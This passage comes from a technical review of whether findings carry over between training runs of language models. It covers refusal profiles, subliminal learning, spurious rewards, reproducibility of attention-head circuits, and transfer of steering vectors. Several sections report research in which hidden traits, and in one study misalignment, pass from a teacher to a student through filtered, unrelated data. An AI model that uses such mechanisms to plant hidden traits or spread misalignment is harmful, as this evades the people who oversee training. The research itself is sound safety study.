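Sharing only the starting weights or only the order of the text made no detectable difference. Each gave a correlation of 0.822, against 0.823 for sharing neither. The correlation depends on whether two models come from the same trained network. The small advantage of the same-seed reruns is less certain, because it comes from three pairs of pretrained models and its error bars account only for variation in which requests were chosen.

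### How often a model refuses

The data recipe matters much more for how often a model refuses than for which requests it refuses. It accounted for 49% of the variance in the average failure rate across the 150 models, while the pretraining run within a recipe accounted for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. These shares are imprecise (the interval for the data recipe runs from 12% to 70%). They are compatible with the correlations because two models' profiles can correlate perfectly even if one model fails 10 points more often on every request. A data recipe can raise or lower the whole profile while the particular run changes the pattern across requests.

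Those details are distinctive enough that Chang and colleagues could correctly pair all 75 pretraining runs across the two rounds of safety training by matching profiles. Matching was still 98% accurate with a random set of 50 requests. They were less accurate at identifying the data recipe of an unfamiliar run, succeeding 48% of the time, compared with 4% for guessing.

Testing one model per recipe is an unreliable way to compare even the average rates. A single model typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.4 points, about as much as the averages varied across recipes (a standard deviation of 3.5 points). Comparing two recipes using one model each gave the wrong order in 23% of cases, judged against the average of all six models per recipe.

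All these models belong to one small family and went through one kind of post-training. Chang and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lu and colleagues in which branches of a single pretraining run differed only in the last 1% of their text. The branches refused differently after identical post-training, so models that share most of a pretraining run may still respond differently to the same post-training.

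### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a student model acquires a trait from a teacher model by training on text unrelated to the trait. They instructed a teacher to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out any reference to owls. A student fine-tuned on the numbers also came to prefer owls, but mainly when the teacher and student were based on the same pretrained model.

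Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason why a shared starting point helps, which a simplified case can illustrate. Let θ be the student's weights before fine-tuning and θ + Δ the teacher's, with Δ small. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by

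ηJᵀJΔ,

where η is proportional to the step size. The inner product of this movement with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. Whatever the input is about, imitation never moves the student against the teacher's change, and usually moves it partly along that change. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J and nothing guarantees this.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposed a more specific mechanism for language models. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's residual stream, and the average shift is a steering vector. Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's residual stream in nearly the same direction. The student acquired almost none of the preference when the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, but did acquire it when they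 added the vector and left out the instruction. Undoing the student's shift along its own vector removed more than half of the acquired behaviour, so the vector explains much, but not all, of the effect.

This mechanism would explain why the starting model matters. Adding a vector changes the meaning of what a model writes, but it also has arbitrary side effects, such as making some numbers slightly more likely. Filtering removes the references to cats but leaves those side effects in the data. A copy of the same model can predict the numbers better by adopting the vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. In a different model, the vector that encodes liking cats has different side effects. Consistent with this, Blank and colleagues found that a model's vectors helped it predict numbers it had written under the same influence, while OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting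 Qwen's numbers.

Two later experiments found large differences between students that shared the teacher's pretrained model and students that did not. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) fine-tuned another copy of Qwen2.5-7B and a Llama-3.1-8B on a million number sequences from a Qwen2.5-7B with a preference for cats. Depending on the training settings, the Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, compared with a few per cent for the Llama student. Each setting had one seed, but smaller experiments with two seeds per student showed the same gap. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that skill at counting letters could also pass through unrelated text. A student from the same model as the teacher gained 16.8 percentage points over its original accuracy, while a student from another family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

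### What the two models need to share

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied the relationship between teacher and student in small models. They used many combinations of training settings and compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table gives the share of students whose preference exceeded that of every control, and the median gain among those students:

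| Teacher and student share | Pythia, 160 million weights | OLMo, 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| The whole pretraining run | 97%, 35.3 points | 86%, 9.6 points |
| Random starting weights only | 47%, 6.0 points | 37%, 2.1 points |
| Data only | 16%, 1.9 points | 48%, 3.4 points |
| Neither | 19%, 0.8 points | 37%, 2.5 points |

"Data" means the order of the text for Pythia and the choice of text for OLMo. Every row has more successes than expected by chance, so a shared start is not necessary. But a shared pretraining run has by far the largest effect in both families. Sharing only the initial random weights helped in Pythia but not in OLMo. The medians exclude unsuccessful students, so they overstate the typical effect, especially between unrelated models.

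Tang and colleagues had to train two new Pythia models to separate the effects of starting weights from those of data, because they found that the released PolyPythias models meant to differ only in their starting weights had not used different seeds for them.

Whether the teacher and student were related mattered less when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The preference then transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But those probabilities can reveal the preference directly, because they include the probability of the animal's name. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing animal names from the training signal stopped almost all transfer from a Pythia model with 160 million weights to one with 410 million.

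Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that misalignment can also pass from teacher to student. They misaligned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B, then trained another copy on its filtered answers to harmless prompts. The student's misalignment rate rose from 6.7% to 57.6%. When the answers were to mathematics problems, it reached only 25.6%, so the amount of transfer depends on the data even when the starting model is the same. All the students shared the teacher's starting model, so the experiment doesn't show whether misalignment would pass to an unrelated model.

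### Random and wrong rewards

The starting model can also determine whether reinforcement learning appears to work. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Before this training, the model scored 49.4%.

| What the training rewarded | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
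|---|---|
| Correct answers | +29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Answers chosen at random | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | +13.8 |

The gain from random rewards is surprising because the training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same problem. If the rewards are random, a correct answer is as likely as a wrong one to fall below that average. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly gained nothing from random or wrong rewards, or got worse. A researcher who tested a new reward only on Qwen could have credited it with an improvement that almost any reward would have produced.

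Shao and colleagues traced much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain to a habit it had before the training, writing Python code in its answers. It did this in 65% of answers, although it couldn't run the code, and those answers were correct more often than the others. Training with random or wrong rewards raised the share above 90%. Without any training, making the model begin its answers by saying it would use Python raised its accuracy by 15.0 points, but the same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

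In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the strengthening of this habit to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much an update can raise a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 0.80 to 0.96, but only from 0.010 to 0.012. They argue that this favours behaviour that was already likely, even when the rewards contain no information.

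Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had seen the MATH-500 test problems during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, both rates were zero. Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced steady gains, but random rewards did not. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found similar signs of memorisation in Qwen3-8B but not in Llama or OLMo.

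**Model strength.** Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, rejected clipping as the cause. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved when they switched it off. They think strong models benefit more because random rewards do them less harm. If n of G sampled answers are correct, the expected loss of useful training signal is n(G − n)/G. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But the loss is also 1.75 when only 2 are correct, so the formula supports their explanation only for models that already get more than half their answers right.

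Chen and colleagues also found gains in a strong version of Llama, so the effect isn't unique to Qwen. This doesn't rule out memorisation, because they report signs of exposure to MATH-500 in both the Llama model it was built on and its teacher model. A smaller, possibly contaminated Qwen model didn't make similar gains, which is better evidence that memorisation alone isn't enough to produce them. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) treats the question as open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

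### The same model at two stages of training

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided many of these differences by comparing two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. The earlier one came from the end of the main pretraining, and the later one had trained on another 5 billion tokens from a more selective mixture. They trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 paired runs for each set of answers, then tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems.

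| Who wrote the stored answers | Average gain, earlier checkpoint | Average gain, later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | +0.6 points | +4.5 points |
| Later checkpoint | +2.9 points | +13.7 points |

The checkpoints in each row learn from the same answers and rewards, so the difference in their results must come from the checkpoints. The first row is weak evidence because one run of the later checkpoint, which rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, accounts for nearly all of the average gain. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average. In the second row, the reported maximum implies that at least six of the later checkpoint's runs improved.

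A checkpoint's current score poorly predicts how it will respond to post-training. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo checkpoints that each solved 3.5% of the problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5%, while the best run from the other reached 55%.

The response to random rewards also changed erratically between checkpoints. When the model generated its own answers during training, the average effect at each of the twelve checkpoints from the later stage ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and exceeded 10 points at only three. OLMo 2 was one of the families that had seemed not to benefit from random rewards. The earlier results used different test problems, so the findings don't contradict each other, but one checkpoint isn't enough to conclude that OLMo doesn't respond to random rewards.

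## Do ablations point to the same components in another training run?

Ablating attention heads often identifies a short list of heads whose removal disrupts some behaviour. Researchers call such a list a circuit, meaning a small set of connected components that carries out one task. A network retrained from another seed usually has heads that do the same job, but they are mostly different heads, often in other layers, and there may be more or fewer of them. Networks derived from one trained network, however, tend to keep its heads in place.

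### The universality hypothesis

The universality hypothesis is that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) traces the idea to Li and colleagues (2015) and Olah and colleagues (2020). In a passage that Trott quotes, Olah and colleagues wrote that researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" if the strongest form of the hypothesis were true, but would have to focus on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year" if it were mostly false.

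Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguished weak universality from strong universality. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that under weak universality, networks arrive at the same algorithms but may encode them differently, while under strong universality their internal representations converge as well.

Whether two networks match can depend on the level at which we compare them. Zhong and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2, and reported that the same data had produced completely different circuits. *On the geometry and topology of representations* re-examined those networks and found that, under certain conditions, their representations share one geometry. *What, Where, and How* (2026) found circuitry for the same concepts in two models of program code, but it was in different layers and built up differently from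 layer to layer. The two models differed in several respects, so we can't tell which difference caused the circuits to differ.

### What counts as the same circuit

Head numbers are arbitrary, so Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, asks what else about a circuit could recur in a retrained model. He proposes five axes of correspondence, and induction heads do well on most of them:

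| Axis | Two circuits match if they | Induction heads in different models |
|---|---|---|
| Function | do the same job | Present in models of many sizes |
| Timing | form at a similar point in training | Similar |
| Position | sit at a similar depth | Roughly similar, relative to the number of layers |
| Relations | work with the same kinds of neighbours | Always rely on a head that attends to the previous token |
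| Weight space | occupy a similar region of the space of weights | Trott knew of no study |

In Trott's own test, on nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, heads that attend to the previous token emerged at similar times but agreed less closely in position. He tracked each network's highest score for such attention through training. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Any two curves that start low and rise once will correlate strongly, so these figures are weaker evidence of similar timing than they appear. The rise was steeper and came slightly earlier in the larger models.

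### Matching heads by what they attend to

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared all the attention heads in a network. They trained 26 configurations of GPT-style models with 7 million to 124 million weights. They did 50 reruns of each configuration, except those of the largest architecture, GPT-2 small, which had five each.

To get around the arbitrary numbering, they matched heads by their attention. For a given text, a head's attention forms a table in which each row shows how one token's attention is divided among itself and earlier tokens. The similarity of two heads is the cosine between their tables, which is 1 if the tables are identical and 0 if they have no overlap. Suppose that one row of a head's table is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). In another run, a head with (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) has a similarity of 0.99 on that row, and a head with (0.8,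 0.1, 0.1) has a similarity of 0.26, so the first is the better match. The stability of head i is

Sᵢ = average over the other runs n of maxⱼ s(i, j),

where s is the similarity averaged over 100 texts, and j runs through the heads in the same layer of run n.

Stability was lowest in the middle layers. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, it averaged about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly. The best match for most heads was at the same depth, but heads in the middle layers often matched heads in neighbouring layers. The gap between the most and least stable layers was also wider in deeper models.

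Early and late layers score high partly because the heads within them are alike. Bali and colleagues compared heads within a single network and found that they resembled each other more in early and late layers than in the middle. When all the heads in a layer attend in much the same way, almost any of them will match a head from another run. Stability also fell sharply as the texts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, but the measure itself may explain some of that drop. The first token can attend only to itself, so the first row of the attention matrix is the same for every head, and that row counts for more in a short text.

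**Weight decay.** Attention heads were less stable in layers with large query weights, which help determine which tokens a head attends to. Bali and colleagues therefore retrained their models with AdamW, an optimiser that applies weight decay by shrinking the weights slightly at every step. Stability rose clearly in the 8- and 12-layer models, and the quality of their predictions hardly changed. It rose much less in shallow models, except those with only attention layers. How consistently heads recur therefore depends partly on the training recipe, and developers may be able to improve it with little loss in prediction quality.

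Bali and colleagues found the residual stream more stable than the heads, but they measured its stability with a different statistic, which ignores rotations of the coordinates, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that features generally recur across seeds, but in rotated coordinates. If so, steering vectors should carry over between runs better than ablations of particular components, once the rotation is known.

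### Similar attention does not mean the same job

Trott's measurements and the matching by Bali and colleagues both describe where heads attend. They don't show what the network uses the heads for, and two heads can attend similarly on one set of sentences while following different rules.

For example, Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, searched Pythia-14M for heads that help the model tell apart the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Heads 1 and 2 of layer 3 both attended from the noun to the adjective. But when they inserted words between the two, as in "friendly sort of lamb", only head 1 still attended to the adjective. Head 2 attended mainly to "of", so it had simply been attending to whatever came just before the noun.

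Ablation tests a head's function more directly, but a weak effect is hard to interpret. Rivière and Trott disabled the two heads in Pythia-14M and six candidate heads in Pythia-410M, then measured how well distances between the model's internal representations predicted human judgements of meaning. Ablation reduced performance about 30 times as much in the small model as in the large one. The large model has 16 times as many heads, and others may have compensated for the disabled ones. So if an ablation has a large effect in one network and almost none in another, the second network may still have the mechanism, with other heads able to perform the same function.

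In the experiments by Bali and colleagues, heads with unstable attention tended to matter more for prediction in deeper layers than in early ones. The correlations were small and noisy, but they give no reason to assume that heads that don't recur in another training run are unimportant.

### Six seeds and six sets of heads

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) used ablation to compare seeds. Xu trained a model with 51 million weights six times on simple stories mixed with a memory task. The text mentioned a secret code, one of 512 codewords, which the model later had to repeat. All six networks learned the task.

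To find candidate heads, Xu measured how much each head's output varied across 2,000 test examples at the point where the model had to answer. If a head ignores the codeword, its output stays close to a single direction, while the output of a head that fetches the codeword spreads over many. The numbers of heads picked out in this way were:

| Seed | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
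| 42 | 4 | – | – | – |
| 271 | – | – | 2 | 2 |
| 149 | – | – | 4 | 1 |
| 256 | – | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 123 | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 314 | – | 3 | – | 2 |

Five of the networks seem to rely on late layers and one on the very first. The signal was only about half as strong in seeds 271 and 149 as in seed 42, so the lists for those two may be incomplete. Xu then removed the heads found in seeds 42 and 271 from both networks and measured the share of codewords they still got right:

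| Heads removed | Seed 42 | Seed 271 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.526 |
| The four found in seed 42 (layer 0) | 0.151 | 0.251 |
| The four found in seed 271 (layers 6 and 7) | 0.838 | 0.273 |
| Random heads in layers 6 and 7 | 0.844 | 0.518 |
| Four other heads in layer 0 | 0.847 | – |

Removing the four heads found in seed 42 destroyed the skill in that model, while removing four others from the same layer had no effect. Removing only the most important head left accuracy at 0.596, so no single head was essential. The heads found in seed 271 did not matter in seed 42, where even removing all 32 heads in layers 6 and 7 left accuracy at 0.826.

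The result for seed 271 is less clear, because removing the heads found in seed 42 did as much damage as removing seed 271's own heads. Xu concludes that both networks use the same four heads in layer 0, and that seed 271 also uses the later ones. But if four particular heads out of 16 mattered in layer 0 of each network, and the starting weights were independent, the chance that the same four head numbers would matter in both is 1 in 1,820. It seems more likely that many heads in that layer contribute to everything the network does. Removing four other layer-0 heads from seed 271 would have tested this, but Xu reports no such control. The result also conflicts with Xu's summary of the cross-seed tests, in which removing another seed's heads has no effect.

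The same procedure found a small set of induction heads in every other model that Xu tested, from 124 million to 7 billion weights. In the smallest of these, removing the six highest-ranked heads reduced accuracy on repeated patterns from 16.1% to 0.85%, while removing random heads from the same layers reduced it to 10.6%. The evidence from the three largest models is weaker because their accuracy was only 1% to 5% before any heads were removed. Overall, the procedure consistently found heads with the same function, but their positions varied between models.

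### One head, two heads or five

The number of heads that carry a task can also differ between seeds. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in ten runs of Pythia-160M. The main task was to complete sentences like "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", where the answer is "Anna". In a partner sentence, Anna gives the drink and the answer is "Tom".

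Instead of removing heads, they ran the model on the first sentence and replaced the outputs of some heads at the last token with those from the second. If the model then preferred "Tom", those heads carried the information that decides the answer. He and colleagues called a set of heads sufficient if this worked for more than 90% of sentence pairs, and looked for the smallest sufficient set in each run:

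| Smallest sufficient set | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| One head | 2 |
| Two heads | 4 |
| Three heads | 3 |
| Five heads (the smallest set found) | 1 |

All ten models got 91% to 99% of the sentences right, so these differences barely showed in their accuracy. The best single head switched the answer in 99.4% of pairs in one run and only 23.6% in another. A strict threshold can exaggerate differences between runs, since a head that works 89% of the time fails and one at 91% passes, but this gap is far too large to be explained that way. A researcher who studied one of the two extreme runs might have concluded that a single head decides the answer, which would have been wrong for eight of the ten models.

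The count is more reproducible under some recipes. In five GPT-2-style models that differed only in their seed, two heads were enough every time.

Swapping the outputs of a set of heads tests whether the set is sufficient to change the network's answer, while removing the heads tests whether the network can do without them. For induction in Pythia-160M, He and colleagues found no sufficient set smaller than twelve heads, although Xu could disrupt induction by removing far fewer. Both results can be right, because a few heads may be necessary without being sufficient. Two teams that used different tests could easily mistake the resulting discrepancy for a difference between training runs.

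### Networks that inherit a trained body

Circuits are much more reproducible when the networks share some training. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer model with 127 million weights in two stages. After the first stage, they kept the network's body (its attention and feed-forward layers) and replaced the tokenizer, input embeddings and output layer, which are the parts tied to the vocabulary. They then trained three copies of this body on English, each with different seeds for the new layers, the data order and the tokenizer.

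To find induction heads, they fed each model a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact repeat. A head counted as an induction head if, during the repeat, it gave an average of more than 30% of its attention to the token that had followed the current token the first time. They measured overlap between runs by the Jaccard index, the number of heads found in both runs divided by the number found in either.

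| Body at the start of the second stage | Induction heads found in any of three runs | Found in all three | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 12 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Trained on sequences of brackets | 19 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Trained on word classes (noun, verb and so on) | 5 | 4 | 0.87 |
| Trained on English | 4 | 3 | 0.83 |

The three runs in the first row began with an identical body but had no induction head in common, so sharing starting weights was not enough to fix where the heads formed. This agrees with the refusal experiments by Chang and colleagues, in which models whose pretraining shared only the starting weights were no more alike than others. Training the body first didn't always fix where the heads formed either. The body trained on bracket sequences hadn't formed any induction heads, so there were none to inherit. In the two bottom rows, the heads common to all three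 runs were exactly those that the body already had.

Fittschen and colleagues also moved the circuit between networks. The body trained on English learned faster in the second stage than a random body. After 30 million words, copying its first layer and six heads (four induction heads and the two previous-token heads they depend on) into a random body reproduced 79% of this advantage. Copying the first layer and six random heads reproduced 37%. Copying the six circuit heads without the first layer reproduced only 15%, because they depend on a constant signal that this layer writes into the residual stream. In Trott's terms, the circuit's relations to other components mattered as much as its function.

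These results rest on one trained body per type of text and three runs from each. But they fit the finding by Haseeb and Tahir that three fine-tuned versions of one Qwen model relied partly on the same heads. Someone who has located a circuit in a base model has good reason to look for it in the same place in models fine-tuned from that base. The location gives little guidance for a model pretrained from scratch. (Even within one run, a circuit can change as training continues, which is a separate problem.)

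### How much circuits vary on a single model

Two searches for a circuit can disagree even when the network is the same, so a difference between seeds needs a baseline. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation for a popular family of automatic methods. One of them, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), finds important connections between components as follows:

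1. Write pairs of prompts that differ in a detail that changes the right answer. "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" needs a number above 32 to complete the year, while a partner prompt with "1701" allows almost any number.
2. Run the model on both prompts and record the signal that each connection carries.
3. For each connection, estimate how much the answer would change if it carried the signal from the other prompt. An exact answer would need a separate run for every connection. The method instead multiplies the difference between the two signals by the gradient, which is the rate at which the answer changes with the signal.
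4. Average the gradient over several points between the two prompts, because it may change along the way.
5. Average each connection's score over all the pairs of prompts, and keep the connections with the highest scores.

A simple example shows the purpose of step 4. Suppose the output is the square of a signal that rises from 1 to 3, so the output rises by 8. The gradient at the start is 2, and multiplying it by the signal's change of 2 gives an estimate of 4. The average gradient between 1 and 3 is 4, and multiplying that by 2 gives the correct 8.

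Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three standard tasks. They repeated each search on 100 bootstrap samples of the prompt set. The resulting circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.561. At that level, two circuits with 20 connections each would share about 14 of them. The overlap was higher with newly generated prompts (0.790) and with paraphrases (0.799).

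A better approximation would remove only some of this variation. When Méloux and colleagues computed the effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the effect of a typical connection still had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. With the simplest gradient-based estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

The method's settings can matter even more than the prompts. On the task with the years, two variants of EAP-IG found circuits of 10 and 28 connections in the same Llama model. Their reported overlap of 0.086 means they shared only three connections. Yet the circuits were about equally faithful, each giving a different answer from the full model on about a fifth of the prompts. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring an average overlap of at least 0.8 under resampling before calling a circuit stable.

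Other search methods are also sensitive to arbitrary choices. ACDC works backwards through the network and prunes connections that seem unnecessary. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) changed only the order in which ACDC visited the heads within each layer, and obtained substantially different circuits. Some of the instability is avoidable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces CEAP, a modified method whose circuits vary less under resampling than the original method's and are about as faithful. It also finds that differently worded templates for the same task activate distinct circuits, so mixing them in one search can make those circuits harder to distinguish.

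### Comparing circuits between runs

Suppose a search finds circuits in two seeds that overlap by 0.50 after their heads are matched. If two searches on the same network find circuits that overlap by only 0.56, nearly all the disagreement between seeds could come from the search. If those circuits overlap by 0.95, the networks probably differ. The comparison therefore needs at least two searches in each network, on separate sets of prompts. Chang and colleagues made the same kind of correction when they split each model's answers into halves before comparing refusals.

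A comparison also needs to account for agreement by chance, which depends on circuit size. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared many defensible analyses of one model by the group of layers to which each mainly attributed a behaviour. With circuit size held fixed, two analyses disagreed about the layer group 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. The analyses had found something real, but not reliably enough to settle where the behaviour is located. Random circuits with more than 1,000 connections touched every component in the network, so at that size any two circuits would seem to agree about which components matter. Matching heads between seeds also increases chance agreement, because it picks the most favourable pairing, so random circuits used as a baseline should go through the same matching.

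Finding different head numbers in two models doesn't show whether the models use the same components. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) applied one procedure to GPT-2 small and DistilGPT2, a model with half as many layers, and found different heads in each. On prompts that the search had not used, removing those heads had a larger effect than removing the controls in both models. The paper treats this as a successful repetition of the procedure and draws no conclusion about a shared circuit.

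Comparing the effects of interventions avoids many of the problems with comparing lists. Xu could show that seed 42 didn't depend on the heads found in seed 271 by removing those heads from seed 42, even if both lists were incomplete. He et al. tested every single head and, where necessary, every pair, so for the smallest circuits they didn't have to rely on a search. Even these tests need many prompts when a result is close to the threshold. In simulations based on the ten Pythia runs, He et al. examined claims that one head fewer would be enough when the true success rate was at most two percentage points below the threshold. Estimates from 100 prompts wrongly supported these claims 38% of the time, and estimates from 2,000 prompts did so 15% of the time.

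## Can a steering vector be moved from one model to another?

A researcher who has a vector that controls a behaviour in one model can steer a second model towards that behaviour by extracting a new vector from the second model or by reusing the original unchanged. Reuse works only if both models encode the behaviour along the same direction. Models from separate pretraining runs generally don't, though it may be possible to translate the vector first. Models fine-tuned from the same base are often similar enough for the unchanged vector to have a useful effect.

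If the original examples are available, extracting a new vector is the safer choice. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), even the best translation method scored 5.6 points lower than new extraction on a measure of how faithfully the vectors steered. Translating an existing vector makes more sense when it took a lot of compute to train, or when it was published without the data used to make it.

### Same function, different coordinates

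The order of the coordinates in the residual stream is arbitrary, like the numbering of heads. In many models their signs are arbitrary too. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that whether the signs are arbitrary depends on how the network normalises the stream before each layer. Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size. It turns (3, 1) into (1.34, 0.45) and (3, −1) into (1.34, −0.45), so a flipped sign is preserved and later weights can compensate for it. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of the coordinates. It turns both vectors into (1, −1), so the difference between them is lost.

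A rotation mixes the coordinates of the residual stream with each other. Normalisation layers usually multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain, which interferes with a rotation, but one can multiply the gains into the neighbouring weights without changing the network's output. After that, any rotation of an RMSNorm network's residual stream leaves its function unchanged, as long as the weights change to match.

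Suppose that network B is network A with the residual stream turned anticlockwise by 120 degrees. In A, adding the vector v = (1, 0) makes replies more polite. In B, the direction that does this is

Rv = (cos 120°, sin 120°) = (−0.5, 0.87).

The cosine between this direction and v is −0.5, where 0 would mean a right angle and −1 the exact opposite. Adding A's vector to B therefore moves the stream half a unit towards rudeness and 0.87 of a unit perpendicular to that, which may have side effects.

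Overlooking sign flips can have the same result. If A's vector is (1, 1, 1, 1) and B has three of the four signs reversed, the right vector for B is (1, −1, −1, −1), and its cosine with A's vector is again −0.5. Sweeney proves that the cosine is zero on average when the signs are random.

To test how much the signs matter, Sweeney shuffled the coordinates of Qwen2.5-1.5B in a known way, with random sign flips, and adjusted the weights so that the model's output stayed the same. Sweeney then transferred a small set of added weights that had been trained on the original model to classify the sentiment of sentences. These added weights raised the original model's accuracy from 0.525 to 0.945. Copied unchanged into the shuffled model, they reached only 0.622. Reordering them to match the shuffle but ignoring the signs gave 0.523, no better than leaving them out. Correcting the signs as well gave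 0.944.

### Finding the rotation

With two real networks, nobody knows in advance how their coordinates are related. The standard way to estimate a rotation is the orthogonal Procrustes fit, which *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) credits to Schönemann (1966):

1. Run both networks on the same texts and record the residual stream at the chosen layer. This gives two tables, A and B, with one row for each token and one column for each coordinate.
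2. Subtract the average of each column.
3. Compute M = AᵀB, which describes how each coordinate of A varies with each coordinate of B.
4. Factor M into UΣVᵀ with a singular value decomposition. U and V only rotate or reflect, and Σ only stretches.
5. Drop the stretching, which leaves R = UVᵀ.

Among all rotations and reflections, this R minimizes the total squared gap between AR and B. A steering vector v, written as a row, translates to vR. In the 120-degree example, if the rows of A are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and the rows of B are the same points rotated by 120 degrees, then M is exactly twice the rotation matrix. Dividing M by two recovers the rotation.

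A general linear map can fit the data more closely than a rotation because it can also stretch the space, but stretching distorts the angles between directions. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared rotations with more flexible maps on language models trained separately on different languages. The closest vector in the other model was the correct counterpart 0.2% of the time without alignment and 88.7% of the time with a rotation. More flexible maps had smaller errors than the rotation but found the correct counterpart less often.

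*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) states that the method requires paired examples, the same number of dimensions on both sides, and a relationship close to a rotation. Two training runs of the same recipe easily meet the first two requirements. The third needs testing, because the procedure returns a best rotation even for two unrelated tables. A convincing test evaluates the rotation on examples left out of the fit and compares the result with that of a rotation fitted to wrongly paired examples.

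### Feature dictionaries from the same model

A steering vector can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent a model's internal activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes which features are active, and its decoder reconstructs the activity by adding up one vector per active feature. Adding a feature's decoder vector to the residual stream steers the model towards what that feature represents. Finding the counterpart of this vector in another model can be hard because the two models' dictionaries may not contain the same features. Even autoencoders trained on the same model, which share its coordinates, find partly different features.

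Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model's activations, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the autoencoder's seed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match in the other autoencoder's dictionary. The shared fraction was 42% on Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features per dictionary, and 30% on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. When they trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features had clear interpretations, so a feature that makes sense to a person may still be missing from the next run.

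*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports higher reproducibility among 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. Most features reappeared nearly every time, and a smaller group almost never did. The dictionaries were smaller (16,384 features) and the study compared only decoder vectors, so the 75% isn't directly comparable with the 30% and 42%. The unstable features often responded to fragments of words or to punctuation. Removing them damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones, which suggests that the features most worth steering with are also more likely to recur.

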